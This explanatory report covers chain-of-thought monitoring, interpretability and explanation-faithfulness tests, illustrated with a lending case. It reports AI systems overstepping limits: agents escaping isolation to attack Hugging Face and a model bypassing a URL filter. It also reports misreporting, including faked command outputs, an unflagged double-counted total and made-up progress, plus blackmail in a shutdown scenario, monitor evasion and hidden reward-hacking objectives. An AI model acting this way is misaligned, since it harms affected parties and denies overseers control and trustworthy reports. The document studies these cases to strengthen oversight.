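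Korbak and colleagues, from several competing AI companies and research institutes, give two reasons to expect that a model's written reasoning can be monitored: models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't have to, and hard tasks force them to. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information passes through a fixed number of layers for each word. A sequence of steps too long for those layers has to go through the written text, which serves as working memory. Planning a sophisticated cyberattack probably takes many such steps, but missing a salary on a bank statement doesn't. The second reason therefore supports monitoring for severe, complicated misconduct much more than explaining a loan summary.

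OpenAI published a broad set of monitorability tests in December 2025, under the title *Monitoring Monitorability*. A second model, the monitor, reads the first model's reasoning and has to work out something about its behaviour. The tests are of three types:

- In an intervention test, researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect the effect on the answer.
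- In a process test, the monitor has to identify how the model reached its answer when there are several possible ways.
- In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to judge whether the result has a certain property, such as a deliberately planted fault in computer code.

The metric multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 of 100 sabotaged programs and clears 90 of 100 honest ones scores 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. One that flags every program scores zero, because it clears none of the honest ones.

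OpenAI found that most leading models at the time were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning at the scale then in use had not materially reduced monitorability.

Another test, which is easier to run, has a general-purpose language model rate the reasoning directly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes rating its legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and its coverage (whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer). Neither rating shows that the model that wrote the reasoning used those steps, because an invented argument could also be legible and complete.

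### The decline OpenAI reported in 2026

Korbak and colleagues warned that monitorability could disappear as developers changed how they build and train models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released nine months after the company's tests, is a reason to take that warning seriously. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. The model's system card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

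Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when the company's researchers told it to. Most of this evidence comes from such hostile tests, so it shows what the model can do under instruction, not how often it would do so in ordinary use. OpenAI also found that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol, and it saw no sign of the model hiding messages in innocent-looking text. When Astra does misbehave, though, its reasoning is now less likely to reveal it. These are all OpenAI's own measurements. The company concluded that it needs ways to audit models that don't depend on the chain of thought.

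A model's design may also affect how much its written reasoning shows in future. Astra uses looped Transformers, which can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes the next word, so more of the reasoning can happen without appearing in the text. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

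### Reading the reasoning of the agents that broke into Hugging Face

The largest public investigation to rely on chains of thought followed a real break-in. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

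Early accounts, such as The Decoder's summary of OpenAI's first report, described the agents as breaking in to steal solutions to the exercises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached a somewhat different conclusion. For the investigation, two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

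The investigators mainly used more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and had AI agents search for who wrote them. The search identified the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. METR estimated that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the message board activity, though some transcripts had parts missing.

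The investigators studied the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. A motive here meant the goal an agent gave in its reasoning for what it did. An AI classifier, which could assign several motives to one agent, tagged 97 of them as interested in the program that would score their work and 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. When the classifier had to choose a main motive, it chose understanding the scoring program for around 60% of the agents and finding solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by learning how the scoring program worked.

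The agents' behavior supports this reading. Many had impossible exercises, because the target software couldn't be broken into by the permitted route. They had already found another way to produce the secret codes that counted as proof of success, so they had little need to steal more answers. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a code obtained by cheating.

OpenAI had never set up that check. An investigator who knew this and saw only the agents' actions might have been baffled by how hard they worked to get around it. The agents' messages and reasoning showed that they believed the check existed.

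The reasoning also showed that agents often recognised the attack was outside their task. One noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were attacking, and concluded, "We should continue." This matters for assigning blame because clearer instructions might not have stopped an agent that already knew it was breaking the ones it had.

METR was much less sure of the numbers than of the general picture. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, so the investigators left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. They didn't have time to check the motive classifications in detail, and they thought the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. Sol was also an awkward choice because about 5% of the attackers ran on it. METR found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that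 Sol had lied.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also faked some of the recorded results of their commands, though the only cases METR found were small, obvious tests. METR found no evidence of agents planning to manipulate their own chains of thought to fool the scorer. Most of the attackers ran on an internal model that METR couldn't query, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. The investigators therefore couldn't rerun that model on a solvable exercise to see whether it still cheated. They had the agents' stated goals and matching behaviour as evidence of the cause, but no experiment to confirm it.

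Outsiders can check even less of the reasoning, because OpenAI let METR publish only thirty raw extracts and METR had to paraphrase others. METR reported no important redactions beyond those it described.

### Using written reasoning in governance

The Hugging Face investigation is a good argument for keeping chains of thought and letting independent investigators read them. Without the chains of thought, METR would have had to infer motives from actions and messages alone. Reading a model's reasoning can also help before its release. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming in the tests.

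That second conclusion is harder to defend than a finding of cheating. An investigator has strong evidence if a model writes that it is going to cheat and then does, but innocent-looking reasoning can come from a model that did nothing wrong or from one that left the incriminating part out. Korbak and colleagues likewise warn that monitoring can catch some misbehaviour but isn't strong evidence of safety by itself. After OpenAI's findings about Astra, a supervisor should give innocent-looking reasoning from the newest models less weight than METR could give GPT-5's.

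The value of the evidence also depends on how the developer trained the model. Suppose a model writes "Let's hack" before cheating on programming tasks. During training, a grader checks the reasoning and lowers the reward whenever it finds that phrase. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it, and the grader can't distinguish between the two. Training may therefore remove the written warning while the model continues to cheat.

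Some developers try to prevent this by showing the grader only the final result. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, and suggests this may be one reason the agents seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read theirs.

Training can still influence a model's written reasoning when the grader doesn't see it. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same parameters usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good can change the reasoning too. Developers who use a monitor to find and fix flaws in their training tasks may also end up selecting for models whose reasoning the monitor doesn't flag. Rewarding only results doesn't make a model candid either. According to Young's account of Anthropic's 2025 study, models that learned to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

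Training the reasoning directly might teach a model to reason more safely, and Korbak and colleagues accept that a large improvement in behaviour could justify a small loss of monitorability. They ask developers to measure the loss, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to release a model. A supervisor would still have to rely largely on what the developer says its graders saw. METR's confidence in the monitoring results for GPT-5, for example, rested partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist.

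The lender sees less of the model's reasoning than METR did, because providers often show application developers only a summary. Even the full text would be more useful for finding errors than for writing the refusal letter. If the notes suggest that the model missed a salary, the officer can check the statements and doesn't have to trust the notes.

A law that gave applicants the raw reasoning could make that reasoning less informative, because the provider would have a reason to train the model to write reasoning that looks careful and inoffensive, whatever the model actually did with the statements. Korbak and colleagues cite this kind of legal and reputational pressure as their reason for making no recommendation on showing reasoning to users. Confidential access for supervisors would probably create less of this pressure, although a company might still worry about which lines an investigator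 would quote in a report.

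## Evidence from inside the model

OpenAI concluded from its tests of GPT-6 Astra that it needs ways to audit a model without relying on the model's written reasoning. An auditor can instead examine the computation that produces the text. For every token that a language model reads or writes, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Unlike the model's parameters, the activations change with each bank statement, so they contain whatever the model has inferred about this applicant.

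Anyone who runs a model on their own computers can record its activations. Finding out what those activations mean is much harder, and is the aim of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks. Suppose the first applicant's missing salary appears on her statement only as "Miller 2,100.00". The lender would want to know whether the model failed to recognise the payment as a salary, or recognised it and then left it out of the summary.

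### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. To build one for salaries, researchers would run the model on thousands of statement lines that people have labelled as salary or not, record the activation h at each line, and fit the weights w and the constant b in this formula:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The output p is the estimated probability that the line is a salary. If the probe gives 0.95 for the "Miller" line, the network contained that information and the error came later. If it gives 0.05, the network probably never identified the payment as a salary.

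Probes take little compute, but each one detects only the concept that someone chose to label. They are also correlational. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, points out that a probe may recover information that the model encodes but doesn't use. The labels can also mislead. If most salaries in the labeled examples are large, a probe meant to detect salaries may have learned to detect large payments instead.

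### Splitting activations into features

Researchers can look for concepts without labelling them first by using a sparse autoencoder. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), describes the problem it is meant to solve. Most single neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts, because a network can express more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a very long list. Its training minimises a quantity like this one:

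‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × Σ |fᵢ|

Here ĥ is the activation rebuilt from the features, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and λ sets the penalty for using many features at once. The input is a huge collection of activations, and the output is a list of unnamed features. A person, or often another language model, then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and labels it. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for music genres that express discontent. Amodei, the company's chief executive, thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

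The list may also be wrong. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested the method on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of those features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. A developer who checks only how well an autoencoder reproduces the activations could therefore trust a list that misses most of the features.

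### Tracing a cause and testing it

An attribution graph shows how features led to one output. For a given prompt, a program calculates how much each feature in a set contributed to later features and to the model's output, then draws these contributions as links. In Amodei's example, someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin".

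Any errors in the features carry over into the graph. Its links are also linear approximations that hold for one prompt, so a different bank statement needs a new graph. A graph of what contributed to the €1,400 in the applicant's summary might not include the "Miller" payment, because the model didn't use it.

Researchers test a suspected cause by changing the activations while the model is running and checking whether its output changes. They can remove a feature (ablation) or strengthen it (steering). When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model started bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. In the loan case, researchers could strengthen the "salary" feature at the "Miller" line. If the average income in the summary rose from €1,400 to €2,100, the model's failure to recognise the payment as salary would be a likely cause of the error.

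As a control, the researchers should try the same push on a rent payment, because a strong enough push might make the model treat any line as a salary. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar control when they inserted a concept into a model's activations and asked the model to report it. The model did so in 54% of trials. Disabling a few attention heads, which copy information between tokens, cut this to 9%, while disabling the same number of random heads didn't lower it. Even a well-controlled intervention shows only that something contributed to the behaviour. If the intervention changes nothing, the model may have another way to reach the same output.

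### Words the model is ready to say

The paper's new method, the Jacobian lens, turns an activation into a ranked list of words. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activation h would change the final layer's activation at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts to get a table J, and then calculated:

scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

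W is the model's own table for converting its final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. "Norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The top tokens are those the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging over many prompts separates this general tendency from what the model is about to produce in any one text.

Many of the words the lens gives never appear in the model's output. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a bug in a program, failed to find one, and decided to insert a fake one. The lens gave "panic" at the point where the model changed its plan and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception.

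The paper compares these representations to a "global workspace", a term from a theory of human consciousness for the small amount of information that a person can report and reason with. When the researchers suppressed the representations, a model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

This finding also means the lens can miss routine computations, because they can bypass the workspace. The researchers warn that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might bypass it too. Recognising a salary on a bank statement may also be routine enough for the lens to miss. The lens also works one token at a time and doesn't show how concepts relate. The lender couldn't tell from a list containing "salary" and "missing" which payment was missing, or whether the model had concluded that one was. Even the researchers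 couldn't make sense of some lists.

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in whole phrases instead. One part writes the description, and another has to rebuild the activation from it. The description can express relations between concepts, but it may include things that aren't in the activation.

### What developers look for before a release

Anthropic now uses several of these methods while training its models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes probes for dishonesty, cheating on tasks and awareness of being tested, among other things. The company ran them on every transcript during most of the models' post-training. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts, and staff read the most concerning ones. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that it found this way, but it never trained the models directly on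 the probe scores. Doing so could have taught them to evade the probes.

Another Claude model then compared the written reasoning in these transcripts with descriptions from a natural language autoencoder. In one case, Mythos 5 had instructions not to access the internet directly. It wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, then used a command that split a web address into pieces to get past a filter. The autoencoder described a "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". This description mostly confirmed what a careful reader could have suspected from the command.

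A case in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, is closer to a lender's work. During an expense audit, the model noticed that two overlapping rules would make it count the same receipt twice. In its visible reasoning, it planned to include both charges and note the overlap. At the same point, the autoencoder produced the phrase "the grader likely won't care", though neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned a grader. The final report contained the double-counted total without any note. An accountant could have found the wrong total by adding up the receipts, but couldn't have seen the internal evidence, which suggests that the model may have treated real work as a test whose grader wouldn't look closely.

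Both examples warrant caution. Anthropic warns in the June card that these autoencoders can hallucinate and that their descriptions don't establish what a model is reasoning about or acting on. The activations in the July card came largely from an early training snapshot of Opus 5, not the version customers use.

Internal evidence can also change how people judge a model's behaviour. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has a section on "deception by omission", which includes cases where the model left out concerning information about the company. In one incident from the card, a tester gave the model fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team, and the model didn't mention them. When Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens, it gave "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model took the results for an attempt to manipulate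 it. But that suspicion doesn't excuse the model for also reporting interpretability progress that it had made up.

These analyses influence a release mainly by showing how far the developer can trust its other tests. The Opus 5 card reports them in a section on the reliability of the alignment assessment, next to a check for models that deliberately underperform.

### When a model recognises a test

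If a model can tell a test from real use, a developer can't assume that its good behaviour in the test will continue after release. Gurnee and colleagues examined this in a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down that day and that he is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional".

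The researchers removed the representations associated with words like "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The model wrote that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. In most runs the model still refused, often saying that blackmail is wrong, so recognising the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour. But a supervisor who had seen only the original result might have concluded that the model never attempts blackmail.

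Other models showed smaller effects. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), which quotes that model's system card, suppressing awareness of tests modestly increased cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions. The suppression mainly affected whether the model mentioned being tested, and had much less effect on its unspoken awareness. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though this had so far changed the model's behaviour only modestly.

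All of these measurements come from Anthropic. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company underestimates how often its models recognise tests. It also objects that most of the evaluators are from the same model family as the model they assess, so they may agree because they share assumptions. An outside auditor could repeat the analysis with different tools, but would need access to the model's activations.

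### The auditing game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment that shows what access an auditor might need. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, summarises it. A red team trained a language model to exploit known flaws in reward models, the models that score answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. One flaw was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Blue teams, who didn't know the objective, then tried to find it using behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data.

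Several blue teams identified the hidden objective and the flaws it exploited. The team that failed had neither the training data nor the model's weights, so it could only send the model prompts and read the answers. Amodei reports that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively, but the DeepMind paper attributes success largely to samples of the training data. One team's failure is limited evidence, and it can't show whether the missing data or the missing weights mattered more. Still, it suggests that an auditor who can only query a model could miss an objective that auditors with more access would find.

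In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to the same model at the start of its responses. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words, even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the planted objective. This suggests that an auditor might get a useful clue without any training data.

But the researchers already knew the answer. An auditor who didn't would have to pick out "reward" and "bias" from a list that also included "chat", "assistant" and "bot". Comparing the model with an ordinary version of it makes the clue much easier to spot, but usually only the developer can supply that version.

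The researchers also tested a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. They counted words such as "secretly" and "trick" in the lens's output on 40 ordinary coding requests. These words were common for the cheating model and almost absent for an unaltered one. Later safety training made them rarer but didn't remove them. On requests unrelated to coding, the lens showed no sign of the problem at any stage, so an auditor who tested only ordinary conversation would have missed it.

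These results support giving outside auditors samples of training data, recorded activations, permission to run interventions, and earlier versions of the model for comparison. METR's investigators had much less access after the Hugging Face attack, when they couldn't even query the model that most of the attackers ran on. It is unclear how well the results would carry over to a hidden objective that emerges by accident, because one that a developer deliberately trains into a model may leave clearer traces.

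### Hopes, doubts and the evidence since

In April 2025 Amodei hoped that interpretability would become an "MRI for AI", a scan very likely to find problems such as deception or power-seeking. He bet strongly that this would happen within five to ten years, and wrote that Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He didn't want governments to require such scans yet, because nobody could say what a law should require. He preferred a rule that companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release.

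Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported less encouraging results the same year. When they tried to detect harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training examples, sparse autoencoders did worse than simple linear probes, and the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match the autoencoders on tasks where the autoencoders had looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality datasets. They describe in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* how early gains kept disappearing once they found a strong method to compare against. The DeepMind study and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* aren't fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

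These results count against one tool more than against internal evidence in general. The probes that did better also read a model's activations.

Nanda made a broader objection in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), arguing that current research, on interpretability or anything else, won't produce highly reliable ways to check the safety of superintelligent systems. One difficulty raised in the post and its discussion is that the absence of deception is very hard to prove. A researcher who finds no sign of deception in a network may have missed it, and nobody knows how much of the network they would have to explain to rule it out. Nanda still considers interpretability worth funding as one safeguard among several. Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reported that Nanda now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

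Work published in 2026 has made internal evidence more useful without answering this objection. Anthropic can now screen a whole training run with probes, and interventions have shown that some of what researchers read in the activations affects behaviour. Sparse autoencoders are also still in use. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outsider's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". These tools can sometimes catch hidden misconduct, but a clean result is still far from showing that a model is safe. Anthropic has little time left to meet its 2027 goal, though Amodei's longer bet runs until at least 2030.

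He also suggested that interpretability could remove a legal barrier in mortgage lending, where lenders must be able to explain their decisions. Interpretability methods don't yet produce the explanation such a law requires. A feature list for the language model might help explain the wrong income figure, but the lender would still have to work out how its scoring model turned that figure into a refusal.

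### Why an API isn't enough

An application developer normally uses a closed model through an API, which accepts and returns text. The provider runs the model on its own servers, so the developer never receives the weights or activations that most of these methods require.

| Method | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Prompts and outputs |
| Probe | Activations for many labelled examples |
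| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a very large amount of text |
| Jacobian lens | Weights and gradients to build it, activations to use it |
| Attribution graph | Weights, gradients, activations and a set of features |
| Intervention | The ability to change activations while the model runs |

The provider could run a probe for the lender and report the result, but the lender couldn't verify it. If the provider handed over the weights, the lender could verify the result but could also copy the provider's main product. The provider could instead let an auditor work on its premises under a confidentiality agreement, as OpenAI did with METR, but few lenders could arrange this for one loan system.

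A lender that chose a model with public weights could run all of these methods itself. *J-Space*, an independent explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example of the Jacobian lens on such a model. The results would apply only to that model, though, and the lender would need staff who could interpret them.

A behavioural test is a better place to start with the missing salary. The lender could take 500 statements for which it already knows the correct income, send them to the closed model, and count the errors by type of payment. The results would show the loan officer which statements to open, though not why the model overlooks a line like "Miller 2,100.00".

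## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

The lender has two possible reasons for refusing the man who earns €24,000 a year and owes €30,000. SHAP gives his debt as the main reason if the baseline is all applicants, and his income if the baseline is approved applicants. Before writing to him, the lender wants to know which explanation matches its scoring model.

Since nobody can observe faithfulness directly, researchers choose something that should happen if an explanation is faithful and check whether it does.

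### Removing the inputs an explanation ranks highest

If debt was the main reason for the refusal, the model's output should change a lot without it. Jay DeYoung and colleagues based two measures on this idea in 2020, for models that read text:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without R)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(R alone)

R is the group of inputs that the explanation ranks highest, and m is the probability the model gives to the decision it reached, which for this man is 0.90 for refusal. High comprehensiveness means the decision depended on the inputs in R. Despite its name, sufficiency is better when it is low, because a low value means the inputs in R almost reproduce the decision on their own.

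A program that removes an input has to replace it with values from a baseline, as SHAP does. With all applicants as the baseline, removing debt raises the man's approval score from 0.10 to 0.40, and removing income raises it to 0.30. With only approved applicants as the baseline, removing debt still raises it to 0.40, but removing income raises it to 0.60.

| Baseline | Reason tested | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
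|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | Debt | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| All applicants | Income | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Approved applicants | Debt | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Approved applicants | Income | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Debt does better on both measures with the first baseline, and income does better on both with the second. With either baseline, the test supports the explanation computed from that baseline, because SHAP and the removal test use the same average scores. The lender therefore can't use the test to choose a baseline.

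The removal test can still catch mistakes once the lender has chosen a baseline. If the lender compares the man with all applicants and its software gives income as the main reason, the test will show that something is wrong with the software. A supervisor should ask the lender to record its baseline before running the test, so that it can't pick one afterwards to suit the result.

Removing inputs can also produce records unlike any the model has seen. The score may then change because the record is strange rather than because the missing input mattered. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) describe the same problem for images in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They replaced parts of each picture with a blurred copy, which looks more natural than a blank patch.

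Another solution is to retrain the model. In the remove-and-retrain test, researchers delete the pixels that an explanation ranks highest from the training images, then train new classifiers on the altered images. If the explanations picked out important pixels, accuracy should fall sharply. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) applies this test to image classifiers, and accuracy did fall sharply for both of the explanation methods it tested this way.

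But this test examines a new model, and the lender wants to know about the original one. If the lender deleted everyone's income from the data and retrained, the new model might get much of the same information from rent. Accuracy would then hardly fall, even if the original model had relied heavily on income.

Removal works better on bank statements, because a statement with one line missing still looks like a statement. To find out whether the language model counted the first applicant's "Miller 2,100.00" payment, the lender could delete that line and request a new summary. If her average income stays at €1,400, the model probably never counted the payment. The lender should run both versions several times, because the figures in a summary can vary by chance.

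### Changing the inputs slightly

Two applicants who are almost identical should normally receive similar explanations. David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola proposed a way to measure this in 2018:

instability(x) = the largest value of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ for any x′ close to x

E(x) is the list of shares that the explanation gives to applicant x's inputs, and x′ is a slightly altered applicant. The formula divides the change in the explanation by the change in the inputs. Suppose the man's shares are -0.15 for income and -0.25 for debt. If someone with €100 more income and the same debt got -0.25 for income and -0.15 for debt, the main reason would switch from debt to income because of a trivial difference, and the instability would be high.

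Because LIME samples at random, two runs on the same application can give different explanations. Pathak (2026) argues in *TRACE* that a lender can't defend an explanation to a regulator if it depends on the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Always using the same seed would only hide the problem, because the letter would still depend on an arbitrary number.

A stable explanation isn't necessarily faithful. If the lender told every applicant "your debts are too high", its explanations would be stable but often false. An unstable explanation can also be faithful, because some models change abruptly. If a decision tree treats incomes above and below €24,050 differently, the man and his near-twin may have got their scores for different reasons. A poor stability result can therefore come from the explanation method or from the model, and the lender has to check the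 model's scores around that point to find out which.

### Scrambling the model

An explanation of a trained model should change if someone replaces what the model has learned with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on saliency maps, pictures that highlight the pixels that supposedly most affected an image classifier's output.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests. The first randomises a network's parameters layer by layer, from the output back to the input, and compares each new map with the original. The second shuffles the labels in the training data and trains a network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than guessing on new images, so if its maps look like those of a properly trained network, the maps can't be showing what the properly trained network learned about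 the images.

Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced nearly the same maps even after the researchers randomised the whole network. Simple gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. People may find such a map convincing because it outlines the bird in the picture, even though it would do so for any network.

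Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The bird was still recognisable in its maps after the researchers randomised several layers, because the method multiplies each gradient by a value based on the pixel itself. But the randomisation almost immediately scrambled the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer. So whether the method passes depends on whether the tester keeps the signs.

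Binder and colleagues found a more serious problem when they compared the randomisation test with a removal test. Guided Backpropagation did badly in the randomisation test but clearly beat simple gradients and Integrated Gradients in the removal test. Binder and colleagues give two reasons why the randomisation test can be misleading.

The first is that it rewards noise. One common measure of how similar two maps are contains this factor:

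(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance (how far they vary together), and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, two identical maps score 2.01/2.01 = 1. Two maps of unrelated random dots have a covariance of about zero, so they score 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. A method that produced only random dots would get an almost perfect result, because its map changes completely every time.

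The second reason is that randomising the layers near the output leaves the earlier layers intact. Suppose a lender's neural network discards postcodes in its first layer. Later layers can't make the postcode matter, so a faithful explanation must give it no weight before or after the randomisation. Some networks also have connections that carry information past the randomised layers. In one such network, the outputs before and after randomisation were clearly correlated, so a faithful explanation should have stayed partly the same.

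Other researchers found that the result depends on the set-up. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that it varies with how the tester randomises the parameters. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a tester can draw new parameters at random or shuffle the trained ones within a layer. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Guided Backpropagation passed once the researchers designed new tasks for the test.

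These critics accept that an explanation should depend on the model it explains. Their results mean that a failure is a reason to investigate a method, but that nobody should use the test to rank methods. The test is even less informative for the lender. SHAP's shares depend on the model's scores, so scrambling the model would almost certainly change them, and both of the man's explanations would pass.

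### Planting a known reason

All these tests are indirect because nobody knows the correct explanation of a real model. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a model that makes decisions in a way they know in advance.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tests saliency maps on pictures that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape. The researchers trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape in the same kind of picture. A faithful map should highlight the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. The maps highlighted the correct object, and they looked different from those of an untrained network. The hint experiments on language models use the same principle, but in those the researchers put the reason in the prompt.

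The lender could run such a test on its own software:

1. Create artificial applicants whose incomes and debts are unrelated.
2. Label them as approved or refused according to debt alone.
3. Train a model of the usual type on these records.
4. Change the incomes and check that the scores stay the same.
5. Run the explanation software and see whether income gets a share close to zero.

The fourth step matters because a model doesn't always learn the rule its trainers intended. If high earners in the artificial data also had low debts, the model might partly rely on income. The explanation software would then correctly list income as a factor, and the lender would wrongly conclude that the software was broken.

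In this test, the lender can compare the explanation with a known answer, which none of the other tests provide. But the lender still can't learn which baseline to use, because when a model ignores income, SHAP gives income a share of zero with either baseline. The two explanations differ only when both inputs matter, as they do in the real scoring model.

A method that finds one simple planted rule may still fail on a model that combines dozens of inputs. It may also fail on a model designed to hide its decision rule, as LIME and SHAP often did with the gender-based credit model that Slack and colleagues built.

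### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

With so many imperfect tests, a company might prefer a ranking of methods based on what the law requires. Sovrano and colleagues published one in April 2026. They started from 30 surveys that together cover over 100 algorithms and kept the ten algorithms that at least ten surveys mention. All ten work with any type of model.

They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties. Three concern faithfulness: whether an explanation includes only inputs that mattered, whether it leaves out only inputs that didn't, and whether it covers the model's full rationale. Two concern robustness (stability and resistance to manipulation), and two concern complexity (brevity and level of detail). A legal expert on the team then decided which properties each provision of the AI Act requires. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a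 partly required one 0.5. The final score is the average of the weighted averages for faithfulness, robustness and complexity, leaving out any of the three that the provision doesn't require.

For Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision, SHAP's score works out like this:

- **Faithfulness:** SHAP gets 5 out of 5 on both required properties, which makes 1.00.
- **Robustness:** It gets 4 out of 5 for both stability and resistance to manipulation, which makes 0.80.
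- **Complexity:** It gets 3 out of 5 for brevity, which makes 0.60.

SHAP's average is 0.80, the highest of the ten. SHAP also scores highest for Articles 13 and 14 (0.84), which cover transparency and human oversight, and for the technical file (0.76). RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to build a set of if-then rules, comes second in both.

Anchors ranks second for Article 86, with a score of 0.68. It explains a decision with a short rule, such as "refused because debt is above €25,000 and income is below €30,000". The study treats stability as mandatory, but Anchors gets only 1 out of 5 for it, and full marks for brevity make up for this in the average. A short reason doesn't help an applicant if the lender would have given a different one by running the method again. If a method had to get at least 3 out of 5 on every mandatory property, only SHAP and RuleSHAP would qualify.

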